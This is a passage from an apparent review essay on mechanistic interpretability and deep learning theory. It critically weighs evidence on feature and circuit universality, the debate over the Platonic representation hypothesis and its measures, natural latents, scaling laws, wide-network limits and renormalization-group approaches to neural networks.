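The pattern is less clear in GPT-2. Its unstable features cover a region with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Even a random region of that size would capture about 60% of the variation in directions drawn evenly from the whole space, so a high overlap between runs is weaker evidence of a shared region than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

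Still, the stable features seem to reflect something GPT-2 has learned, because almost no features were stable in a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, although an automatic method could produce convincing descriptions of many of them. Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. An older design had almost no unstable features at a similar level of sparsity, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. This partly explains why earlier studies reported that more than 90% of features were shared.

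Researchers can avoid dictionaries by comparing a fixed list of concepts. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) does this for two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. For each concept, such as Python's `for` loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active in every prompt containing it. He then excluded those that were also active when the same word appeared outside its normal role, for instance in a comment, and calculated the fraction left.

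Concepts with many dedicated neurons in one model tended to have many in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for 58 Python concepts and 0.67 for 57 Rust concepts. The location differed, with the clearest signal around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for where or how they represent it.

That is a reasonable summary of these two models, but the measurement is crude. A neuron counted as active if the absolute value of its output was above 0.5, and much lower thresholds gave no useful pattern. If the two models' activations differ in overall magnitude, a fixed threshold could shift the apparent location. Some of the agreement may also come from the programming languages, since Wilam found that a concept scores higher when its keyword is less ambiguous.

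### Different heads, same procedure

The best evidence for a shared procedure comes from following models through training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia models at many points during training on 300 billion tokens in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). In the 160-million-weight model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over that role, and the model still preferred the right name.

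To see whether the procedure had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the circuit at the end of training and devised a measurement for each of its steps. For example, they disabled the S-inhibition heads' connections to the name movers and compared the damage with that from disabling all inputs to the name movers. The heads involved at each step generally accounted for more than half of the possible effect, and those at the final step for more than 70%. These figures stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed and were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights.

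The circuits differed slightly between sizes of Pythia. The 160-million-weight model detected the repeated name with induction heads alone, whereas the larger models also used duplicate token heads. The Pythia models also had heads that lower the score of a name that has already appeared. These heads mostly act on the repeated name, which helps the model reach the right answer, whereas in GPT-2 small such heads work against it.

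All of these models have similar designs and were trained on the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 example sentences for this task and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

Tigges and colleagues also disagree with Xu about Pythia. They found that name movers were among the main contributors to the answer, while Xu found that Pythia 1B did slightly better without them. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each study chose the heads. Tigges and colleagues required a head to behave in the right way and to lower the right name's lead when disabled, so they could never have classed a harmful head as a name mover. They also measured effects along particular routes through the network, whereas Xu measured the final accuracy, after other heads could have compensated. Someone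 could settle the question by applying both methods to the same heads in Pythia 1B.

Hu and colleagues cite the work by Tigges and by Gerasimov as examples of a stable pattern at a higher level than the parts that change. The results tend to support this. Particular heads change during training, and single features can change with the autoencoder's random seed, while the procedure and the larger subspace change much less. But sharing does not always increase as descriptions get coarser. Half of the single features in GPT-2 were very stable, while Xu's *kinds* of head, which are coarser than heads, varied greatly in importance from model to model.

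Xu's results also don't show that the three models follow different procedures. A model can favour "Mary" by copying the name that occurs once or by suppressing the one that occurs twice, and both methods fit the rule "remove the repeated name and output the other". The methods differ when the model could also output other words, because suppressing "John" does not raise "Mary" above "the cashier". Researchers would have to test the rule with the same swaps in each model to find out whether the models share it, and none of these experiments did that across model families.

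For now, the most plausible explanation of why ten separately trained language models all answer "Mary" is at a level between individual heads and the task as a whole. Copying a word, noticing a repetition and suppressing a word that has already appeared are useful in nearly all text, so training probably gives most models some heads that do each. Models seem to vary in how much they rely on each kind of head, so a researcher still has to examine a particular model to find out.

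## What exactly converges in the representations of large models?

Researchers can also compare two models without looking for matching heads or features. They give both models the same items and check whether items that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's. This works even for an image model and a language model. But researchers can compare closeness more or less strictly, and a dispute that began in 2024 shows how much the answer depends on how strict the comparison is.

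### Counting shared neighbours

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, pictures and text are like two sets of shadows, and better models recover more of the reality behind them.

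Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the pictures' captions. An image model turned each picture into a list of activations, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each item i, Huh and colleagues found the k nearest other items in model A, N_A(i), and in model B, N_B(i). They then averaged the overlap over all n items:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

In an invented example with five items and k = 2, each model places the items along a line. The image model puts the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the wolf at 2.5, the bus at 7 and the car at 9. The language model puts the wolf at 0, the cat at 4, the dog at 5, the car at 7 and the bus at 8.5, perhaps because people often write about pets and cars in the same stories.

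| Item | Nearest two in the image model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, car | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Bus | car, wolf | car, dog | 1 |
| Car | bus, wolf | bus, dog | 1 |

The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6. This is only 0.1 above chance, because two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) = 0.5 on average. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the chance score is about 0.01.

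Using k = 10, Huh and colleagues found that language models that predict text better also share more nearest neighbours with image models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

### Similarity by chance

Other measures compare all the items at once. One of the most common, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), takes each model's table of similarities between every pair of items, subtracts the averages, and calculates, roughly, the correlation between the two tables. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores tend to rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common.

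This happens partly because larger models have more activations. If the activations of two unrelated models each vary in effectively 100 dimensions, their CKA on 1,024 items will average about 0.10, and with 300 dimensions it will average about 0.29. The chance score for shared neighbours doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances to match by luck.

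To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled the captions among the pictures and, for each shuffle, repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold t that only about 5% of shuffles scored above, and replaced each raw score s with (s − t)/(1 − t), or with zero if s was below t.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry. They called this the Aristotelian hypothesis and described it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

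Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove or reverse a trend. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, while a large one has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55. Their corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the larger model now looks less similar. Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85.

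That reversal is striking but weak evidence, because it comes from only three model sizes, which would fall into any particular order by chance one time in six. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

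This doesn't make the correction wrong. A large model's score that is close to chance is poor evidence of similarity, but it isn't evidence that the model is less similar than a smaller one.

The trend in shared neighbours isn't completely secure either. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before comparing models. Shi and colleagues found that, at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between model size and shared neighbours was 0.84 with the same cap and −0.92 without it.

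### Ten neighbours among 15 million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions the neighbour evidence in another way. In a set of 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. It will then be the nearest neighbour in both models, however differently they organize cars. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in the image model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make.

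When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score between image and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour in ten to about one in 125. Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets. The score between image and language models was stable when k grew with the set so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items.

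Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this collapse to the larger test comparing much finer distinctions. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. They measured the fall on sets of up to 16,384 pictures. Their typical slopes imply that making the set ten times larger multiplies the score by about 0.27 for an image model and a language model, 0.62 for two image models, and 0.98 for two copies of Pythia trained from different random starts. If the neighbours were random, the factor would be 0.1.

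The small test was therefore coarse, which Huh and colleagues' conclusion doesn't reflect. Two models with the same representation would share all their neighbours however many items one tested. The copies of Pythia also show that a large test set doesn't by itself make the score collapse.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better captions would increase the agreement between image and language models. They wrote descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures in ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into classes. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between image models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects a few broad directions of variation, but only 51% to 58% when measured by the rank correlation of all pairwise distances.

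They conclude that image and language models share coarse categories but organize the details differently. But in one of their results, the rank correlation within a single ImageNet class, where the distinctions are finest, reached 77% to 85% of the level for image models, which is closer than for the set as a whole. So the disagreement can't be only about fine details.

The upward trend also does not clearly continue. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, and those that did better than the original set on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer shared more neighbours with image models. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

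### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are a local measure that depends only on *which* items are near each other, while CKA is a global measure that also depends on *how* near they are. Separating these differences required a global measure that does not depend on distances.

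They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example with five items, the image model's tree links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–bus and bus–car. The language model's tree links wolf–cat, cat–dog, dog–car and car–bus. The trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5. Across the 204 pairs of real models, this score, corrected for chance, also tended to rise with model size, and You and colleagues concluded that relations between items converge globally as well as locally.

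But the tree is a less global measure than it seems. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the item's shortest possible link. Both shared links in the example are of this kind. In real models, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links, though they also make up 84% to 85% of each tree. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between trees and neighbours. The remaining links do show some shared global structure, since they matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models.

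You and colleagues then added distances. If two models share a link but give it distances d_A and d_B (after rescaling), it counts as

exp(−|ln(d_A/d_B)| / τ)

instead of 1. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. For example, a link whose distances differ by 10% counts as 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. The average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these settings, and the tree score fell almost identically.

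The 6% is less dramatic than it sounds because this setting heavily penalizes even a 2% difference. The 39% is about what we would expect if the distances typically differed by around 10%. Whether 10% is small depends on how much distances vary, and in spaces with many dimensions they are often all quite similar. The formula also guaranteed some fall. The better evidence is that the increase in similarity with model size flattened as the required agreement became stricter.

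### Ordering the criteria

Shi and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by arranging the criteria according to strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. From strongest to weakest, two models might have:

1. the same distances between all items
2. the same order of all those distances, from shortest to longest
3. the same ranking of the other items by distance from each item
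4. the same k nearest neighbours for each item

The order of all distances also determines the spanning tree, but neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other. The criteria therefore form a *lattice*, a partial order in which any two criteria have a weakest criterion that implies both (here, having the same neighbours and the same tree).

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is at the top of the lattice, but their evidence is from near the bottom. For example, squaring every distance in a model's representation would leave its neighbours and tree unchanged but could lower its CKA with the original. Someone who compared only neighbours would therefore judge the two representations identical.

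Such a distortion doesn't seem to account for the difference between real image and language models, though it could have explained why neighbours converge more than distances do. Shi and colleagues fitted the distances in one model to those in the other for 136 pairs of models. Allowing any order-preserving curve instead of a straight line typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. The models also differ in which items are further apart.

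The researcher chooses the criterion for convergence, much as a physicist chooses the blocks, but whether two models meet it is a fact about the models. Image and language models share many more neighbours than expected by chance and agree on broad categories. However, an image model and a language model are much less alike than two models of the same kind, and it is uncertain how far the gap is closing.

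### Does the world fix the abstractions?

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealized world, where each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. They consider a learner that compares observations and judges which ones tend to occur close together in time. It ends up giving events a and b the similarity

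log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

plus a constant. If the two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, this is log 4, or about 1.39, whether the learner has seen pictures or read descriptions. The argument fails once a description leaves something out. "A dog on a beach" fits countless photographs, which may be why image and language models agree more on categories than on detail.

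*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the models' representations align but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but the convergence in the idealized proof does have a definite endpoint, the table of similarities given by the formula.

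The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is a more general version of the idea that the world fixes the abstractions. It holds that the physical world can be summarized well by certain high-level variables, and that very different learners will tend to find the same ones. *Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of this precise. A *latent* is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. It is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

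- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, the parts of the system are independent of each other.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent from any one part.

The standard example is a gas in equilibrium, divided into well-separated chunks. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in another, and any one chunk is enough to estimate the temperature accurately. The chunks must be large enough for this, since three molecules would give a very poor estimate. The independence also fails in a fluid at its critical point, where even distant regions remain correlated given the temperature.

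*Natural Latents* considers two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a system but may explain them with different latents. Suppose the system has two parts. If Alice's latent is redundant, she can calculate it from either part alone. If Bob's latent mediates, the two parts are independent once we know it. Given Bob's latent, the two calculations of Alice's latent are therefore independent, yet they always give the same answer. This is possible only if Bob's latent determines Alice's. If both latents are natural, meaning that each is redundant and mediates, then each determines the other, and Alice and Bob can translate between them.

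This result shows when concepts carry over from one learner to another, regardless of how the learners work inside. It doesn't show that most useful concepts are natural latents, or that neural networks will represent them. It also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. A comment in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the result isn't robust if they only approximately agree, as two real models would.

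The main rival explanation for this convergence is that current models have been trained on much the same human-made data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they use cameras built for human eyes and words for things that matter to them. Cars, for example, are prominent in both pictures and text because people care about them. Koepke and colleagues say we would expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories, and Huh and colleagues concede that researchers' preference for humanlike systems may also contribute to the convergence.

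In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how shared structure in the data can be enough for representations to converge. They invented pairs of languages in which each sentence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into two, then four, and so on to 16 visible tokens. The two languages use the same rules for the upper expansions but different rules and vocabulary for the lower ones. Two sentences count as translations of each other if they have the same upper symbols.

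Doshi and colleagues trained one transformer on each language. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbours in the two networks, most of all in the middle layers, and the similarity was weaker for languages that shared fewer levels. They derived this pattern from the best possible way to predict the next token. A predictor has to work up from the visible tokens to the hidden symbols and then back down to the next token, so the shared symbols matter most in the middle of the calculation.

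Like the physicists' explanations, this one rests on a derivation, but it doesn't explain where the shared structure in real data comes from. The upper symbols could stand for the world itself or for human ways of describing it. These two views make similar predictions for models trained on the human internet, but would make different ones for systems trained on something else.

Models that predict the forces between atoms are further from everyday human categories, but the evidence from them is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of whole structures that found strong alignment between two such models, and a comparison of single atoms that found almost no shared neighbours. Here too, the result depends on the criterion used, and these models may also share training data.

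### Similar arrangement, different use

Two models could use their representations differently even if every input had the same nearest neighbours in both. If we rotate every point on a map by 90 degrees, the distances between them stay the same, but anyone who still reads "up" as north will go the wrong way.

Doshi and colleagues found this in networks trained on both of their invented languages. They trained a simple readout to identify a hidden symbol from the activations for one language, then tried it on the other. If the training data had no sentences mixing the languages, the readout failed, however much data they used and however similar the two arrangements were. With some mixed sentences it worked, but halving their proportion roughly doubled the data needed.

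Some convergence may come from the training method rather than from the world or the data. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress data and reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met their criterion for shared neighbours, because each network's output layer can undo whatever stretching its first layer introduces. With the penalty, the runs agreed reliably once there was enough data.

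*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that correlation-based measures can't solve what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows seen at dusk, it might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk". Even a perfect match between two models wouldn't settle which. The paper recommends studying what representations do in a task.

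Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear map was enough to connect an image model to a language model, which could then describe pictures and answer questions about them. This is better evidence of convergence than shared neighbours, because the language model has to use the image model's representations.

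## Which regularities hold across networks whatever their circuits?

Developers can predict a language model's average error fairly well before they train it, from its size and the amount of text they plan to use. At that point the model has no circuits or features to study. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that regularities like this are the beginnings of a theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would describe how training changes a network, mostly through averages over many weights and examples, and would make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

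- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, a deep network without its nonlinear steps learns the strongest patterns in its data first.
- Networks become easier to describe in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Some large-scale quantities follow simple laws.
- Theorists can work out how to adjust some training settings when other settings or the size of the network change.
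- Networks with different designs and training data resemble each other in some ways.

One of the simple laws concerns gradient descent, the basic training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the loss. The learning rate η sets the step size. If the loss has curvature s in some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom along it by 1 − ηs. When s exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot by more each time. In image classifiers of three designs, trained on all their data at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed near it. With a learning rate of 0.01, that would be a curvature of about 200, whatever circuits the network was forming.

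Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is its psychology. They compare these roughly to Marr's levels, with learning mechanics at the hardware level. Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the opposite end of Marr's scale, the computational level. The difference shows that the word "level" is of little help here, because a theory can start from individual weights and still predict only averages, as the physics of gases does.

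### How loss depends on size and data

The loss of a language model is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Under a *scaling law*, this loss falls as a power of the model's size or of the amount of training text. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, review the measurements and put the exponents for text below about 0.1, so the loss falls steadily, but even a small reduction requires a large increase in model size or training text.

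| Exponent | Tenfold growth multiplies the loss by | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 4 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 times |

These figures assume that the loss could fall all the way to zero. It can't, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Later researchers therefore added a floor E, so that a model with N weights trained on T tokens has a loss of

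L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Tᵇ

where they fit the other constants to measurements. The floor makes a large difference to the exponent. Suppose that ten times as much text lowers a model's loss from 2.7 to 2.2. With no floor, the exponent is 0.09, and another tenfold increase should bring the loss to 1.79. With a floor of 1.7, the part that can still fall has halved, so the exponent is 0.30 and the next loss should be 1.95. Physicists have a similar problem with magnets, since they need to know the critical temperature accurately before they can measure an exponent.

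### Very wide networks

A neuron that follows a layer of width n adds up n weighted inputs. If the weights start at random with a typical size of 1/√n, the sum has about the same spread at any width. By the central limit theorem, its distribution is also nearly Gaussian, whatever distribution the weights came from.

Whether a very wide network learns new features during training depends on how the researcher scales its output. If the final-layer weights have a size of about 1/√n, where n is the network's width, each weight hardly moves, but the small movements add up to a large change in the output. In this *lazy* regime, the network behaves like linear regression on a fixed set of features. If the final-layer weights have a size of about 1/n, the other weights have to move further to compensate, and the network learns new features, which is called the *rich* regime.

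The same contrast appears at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, the larger network's weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When the multiplier was 300 times larger, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The infinite-width limit therefore depends on the choice of scaling, as the limit of a sum of random numbers does.

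Theorists have used the rich limit to save much of the trial and error in tuning wide networks. Suppose an optimizer moves every weight in a hidden layer by the same small amount at each step. The effects of the initial random weights partly cancel, but the updates mostly push in a common direction, so their effects add up in proportion to the width. In a network four times as wide, one step changes a neuron's input about four times as much, so the best learning rate is about a quarter as large. The *maximal update parameterization* builds such factors into each layer, so developers can find the best setting on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. The number of weights in a hidden layer grows as the square of its width, so a trial at width 256 needs about 1/256 as many as one at width 4,096.

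In one test on transformers of several widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard scheme but stayed nearly constant under the new one. The derivation holds for infinite width, though, and doesn't establish how wide a network has to be for the transfer to work. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a small set of statistics of the network converges quickly as width grows and approximately determines the best settings. They also report that many theorists believe practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. That belief would be false if finite size had some general benefit that researchers couldn't get any other way.

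### The same image from the same noise

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Simon and colleagues show three such models that produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise. Two are built from a convolutional network called a U-Net and one from a transformer.

Part of the explanation is that the task has a single best solution. For any noisy image, the training data determine the best guess at the clean one, so all perfect denoisers would give the same output. But a perfect denoiser for a finite training set would only reproduce images from that set, while these models can produce new ones, so they must depart from the perfect solution in similar ways. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have made accurate quantitative predictions by assuming that diffusion models are biased towards local information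 and adapt to the geometry of images. If that is right, the agreement comes from the data and the biases that the designs share, and researchers can explain it without matching up the models' internal components.

### A checklist from physics

It is tempting to call all of these regularities universal. When physicists claim universality for magnets near their critical temperature, they can point to five things:

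1. a defined class of systems, such as magnets with short-range forces and a given dimension and symmetry
2. a notion of scale, which is the distance between spins
3. a coarse-graining step, which replaces each block of spins with one
4. a few relevant parameters, such as the distance from the critical temperature
5. a derivation that the other parameters fade

Wide networks *before* training meet these conditions about as well as magnets do. The class consists of networks whose initial weights are independent and have finite variance. Adding inputs together is the coarse-graining step, and the central limit theorem shows that only the mean and variance of the weights still matter after it. By contrast, different generators produce identical images, which shows that some differences between their designs don't matter, but no coarse-graining procedure identifies which ones.

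The scaling laws measured in language models are a weaker case of universality than their smooth curves suggest. The class of systems they cover is a family of architectures that people happen to have tried. The number of weights measures a system's size, whereas scale in the physicists' sense concerns how coarsely one describes a given system. The most encouraging similarity to universality in physics is that researchers need only a few quantities to predict the loss. But as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, no theory can yet robustly predict the exponents for realistic networks in advance. The laws are therefore closer to Guggenheim's curve for eight fluids than to the calculation that later explained it. They are also weaker than his curve in that networks trained on different kinds of data can share the power-law form without sharing an exponent.

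Some exponents may be more general. When data are scarce and the model is very large, enlarging it further brings the loss closer to a limit set by the data. In many models the remaining gap is proportional to 1/N, where N is the model's size, so doubling the size halves the gap. This exponent comes from ordinary averaging and reveals little about the task. It isn't fully universal, since Atanasov and colleagues found that a sufficiently uneven weight structure changes it.

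### Deriving an exponent from the data

Atanasov and colleagues can calculate the other exponents for much simpler learners. In *ridge regression*, a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and training penalizes large weights by λ times the sum of their squares. With few examples, independent features will look correlated by chance. Atanasov and colleagues show that the average effect of these chance correlations is to replace λ with a larger penalty κ, which they call a renormalization of the penalty.

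The simplest case has N independent, equally variable features, P examples and no penalty. Then κ is N/P − 1 if there are more features than examples, and zero otherwise. With 200 features and 100 examples, κ is 1. Each fitted weight is then on average 1/(1 + κ), or half, of its true value, because 100 examples can constrain only half of the 200 directions. Another random set of 100 examples would give quite different weights but, in large problems, almost the same test error.

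Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* presents this work as a possible step from Kepler's laws towards Newton's. The comparison fairly describes the aim, but the headline goes too far. In the simplest case, with 100 examples and noisy answers, the noise adds ten times its own variance to the test error of a model with 110 features, but only a ninth of that variance with 1,000 features. The larger model overfits the noise much less, but it also fails to learn 90% of the true pattern, compared with 9% for the smaller model.

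Real data vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the variance in the k-th strongest direction is proportional to k⁻ᵃ, with a greater than 1. If the correct weights are about equally large in every direction, and there is no noise or penalty, the error falls as P^−(a−1), where P is the number of training examples. With a = 1.1, the exponent is 0.1, and ten times as much data removes about a fifth of the error. With a = 2, the exponent is 1, and the same increase removes nine tenths. In this model, the exponent therefore depends on the data and can take any value in a continuous range. It also depends on how the correct answer is spread over the directions.

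That doesn't rule out universality. In magnets whose forces fall off slowly enough with distance, the critical exponents also vary with the rate of decay. One could similarly define a class of learning problems for each value of a, within which most other facts about the data make no difference. Atanasov and colleagues derive their results by replacing the data with Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations. This works for many high-dimensional problems but can fail in low-dimensional ones. Their models also have fixed features, and they absorb the randomness of the sample into κ in one step rather than by repeated coarse-graining.

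### Removing what the network can't learn

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, come closer to the physicists' procedure. They start with an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime, whose output is a sum of patterns, and rank these from easiest to hardest to learn. They then add a small correction, U, which could come from finite width or from a change to the loss function. The network can't learn patterns beyond a certain point in the ranking, which depends on the amount of data.

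Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the hardest patterns a few at a time and adjust the remaining parameters to account for the removed patterns. After each removal, they stretch the ranking to cover its original range. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, had removed unlearnable patterns in a similar way. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add the stretching, which lets them sort parameters into relevant and irrelevant.

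The correction U grows with each round, so it is relevant. But the procedure stops at the threshold, and more data moves the threshold further down the ranking, leaving fewer patterns to remove. U then grows less before it affects anything the network can learn. Two networks that differ in U therefore become more alike as they get more data, and both approach the infinitely wide network. Their differences fade because there is less coarse-graining to do, whereas in a magnet the coarse-graining itself makes the differences between materials fade.

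Peraza Coppola and colleagues checked their equations in simulations. A system trained on 500 examples had larger scaled errors than one trained on 1,000. When they changed two of the smaller system's settings according to the equations, its errors matched the larger system's on the patterns both shared.

The approach to the limit can be very slow. In their main example, the slowest-falling part of the loss is proportional to P^(−1/6) and the largest correction to P^(−1/3). The ratio of the correction to the loss therefore shrinks only as P^(−1/6), and making this ratio ten times smaller takes a million times as much data. A theory that is correct in the limit could still mispredict the loss of every network that people can afford to train.

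The calculation meets every item on the checklist in some form, but the fit is looser than for a magnet. The correction couples patterns that are far apart in the ranking, and it has a range of possible growth rates instead of one. The equations change from round to round, so the only fixed point of the usual kind is the infinitely wide network. The equations also assume strong regularization, under which the theory can't be used to distinguish training error from test error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave the comparison with real-world networks to future work and point out that there is no standard definition of scale for data or models.

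### Renormalization as a tool for interpretability

In 2025, Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, of the research organisation PIBBSS, set out a two-part agenda for using renormalization to study what networks represent, as well as how their loss falls. *Implicit renormalization* is a theory of how a network builds up some distinctions and discards others as it trains or processes an input. *Explicit renormalization* is what an investigator does to turn a trained network into a description people can understand. They regard sparse autoencoders as an early attempt at the explicit kind.

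The two parts are meant to check each other. If an investigator's simplified description fits the course the network's own representations took, it probably captures an abstraction the network uses. If it doesn't, the investigator may have imposed a human category or lost something important. Greenspan and her colleagues say that two scales are separate if the individual weights and activations make no further difference once the aggregate features are fixed. This closely resembles Woodward's conditional irrelevance, so researchers could test proposed descriptions by swapping activations.

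The main difficulty is deciding what to group into a block. The spins in a magnet have positions, so it is obvious which ones are neighbours. A network has no given measure of distance between features, and attention can connect words that are far apart. *Renormalization Redux*, a companion article to the agenda, identifies at least three candidates for scale: the network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of the data. One existing approach treats each layer as a round of coarse-graining, while another ties scale to the resolution of the input. The article leaves open how these are related.

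The direction of renormalization in a network is also disputed. The agenda described training as running from coarse to fine, but one reader objected that the process should run from fine to coarse because a network discards detail to reach an answer. The reply was that both can be right, since a network may lose detail as it processes an input but gain structure as it trains. That is reasonable, but it leaves the renormalization of a network undefined until someone specifies which process they mean.

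In the discussion of *Renormalization Redux*, a physicist asked for the *regulator*, the explicit rule for cutting off detail, and its justification. In a crystal, for instance, one can ignore anything smaller than the spacing between atoms. Respondents suggested that a rule for forming blocks could serve as the regulator, and proposed the ratio of depth to width as one cutoff and something in the data as another. They admitted that nobody yet knows how the two would work together, which largely concedes the objection for now.

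Another reader imagined being given chemical measurements from every part of a tiger, in random order. Averages over them might give the tiger's temperature, but the reader doubted they would ever reveal its organs. A trained network might also have specialized parts that averaging would hide. The reply was an analogy with the physics of metals that contain impurities. A physicist can start with a theory of the pure metal, then treat the few nearest impurities individually and the distant ones as statistical noise. Similarly, one might explain a particular behaviour by a few circuits plus a statistical account of everything else. Wang and colleagues used a cruder version of this approach when they replaced heads in GPT-2 small with their average outputs.

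This seems the most promising idea in the exchange, because it gives circuits and averages different roles, but it is still only a hope. The replies also concede that theories close to the Gaussian limit capture only correlations in the data, and that their success on a standard set of handwritten digits is something of an accident.

A third objection, which received no direct answer, is that we have to decide what matters before we can remove noise, and the network alone doesn't determine what matters. Preserving every next-token prediction would keep too much. A model might digress and then return to the point, which would change many tokens but perhaps nothing anyone cares about. Physicists face this choice too, but they usually know which quantity they want to predict before they choose their blocks.

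### What averages leave out

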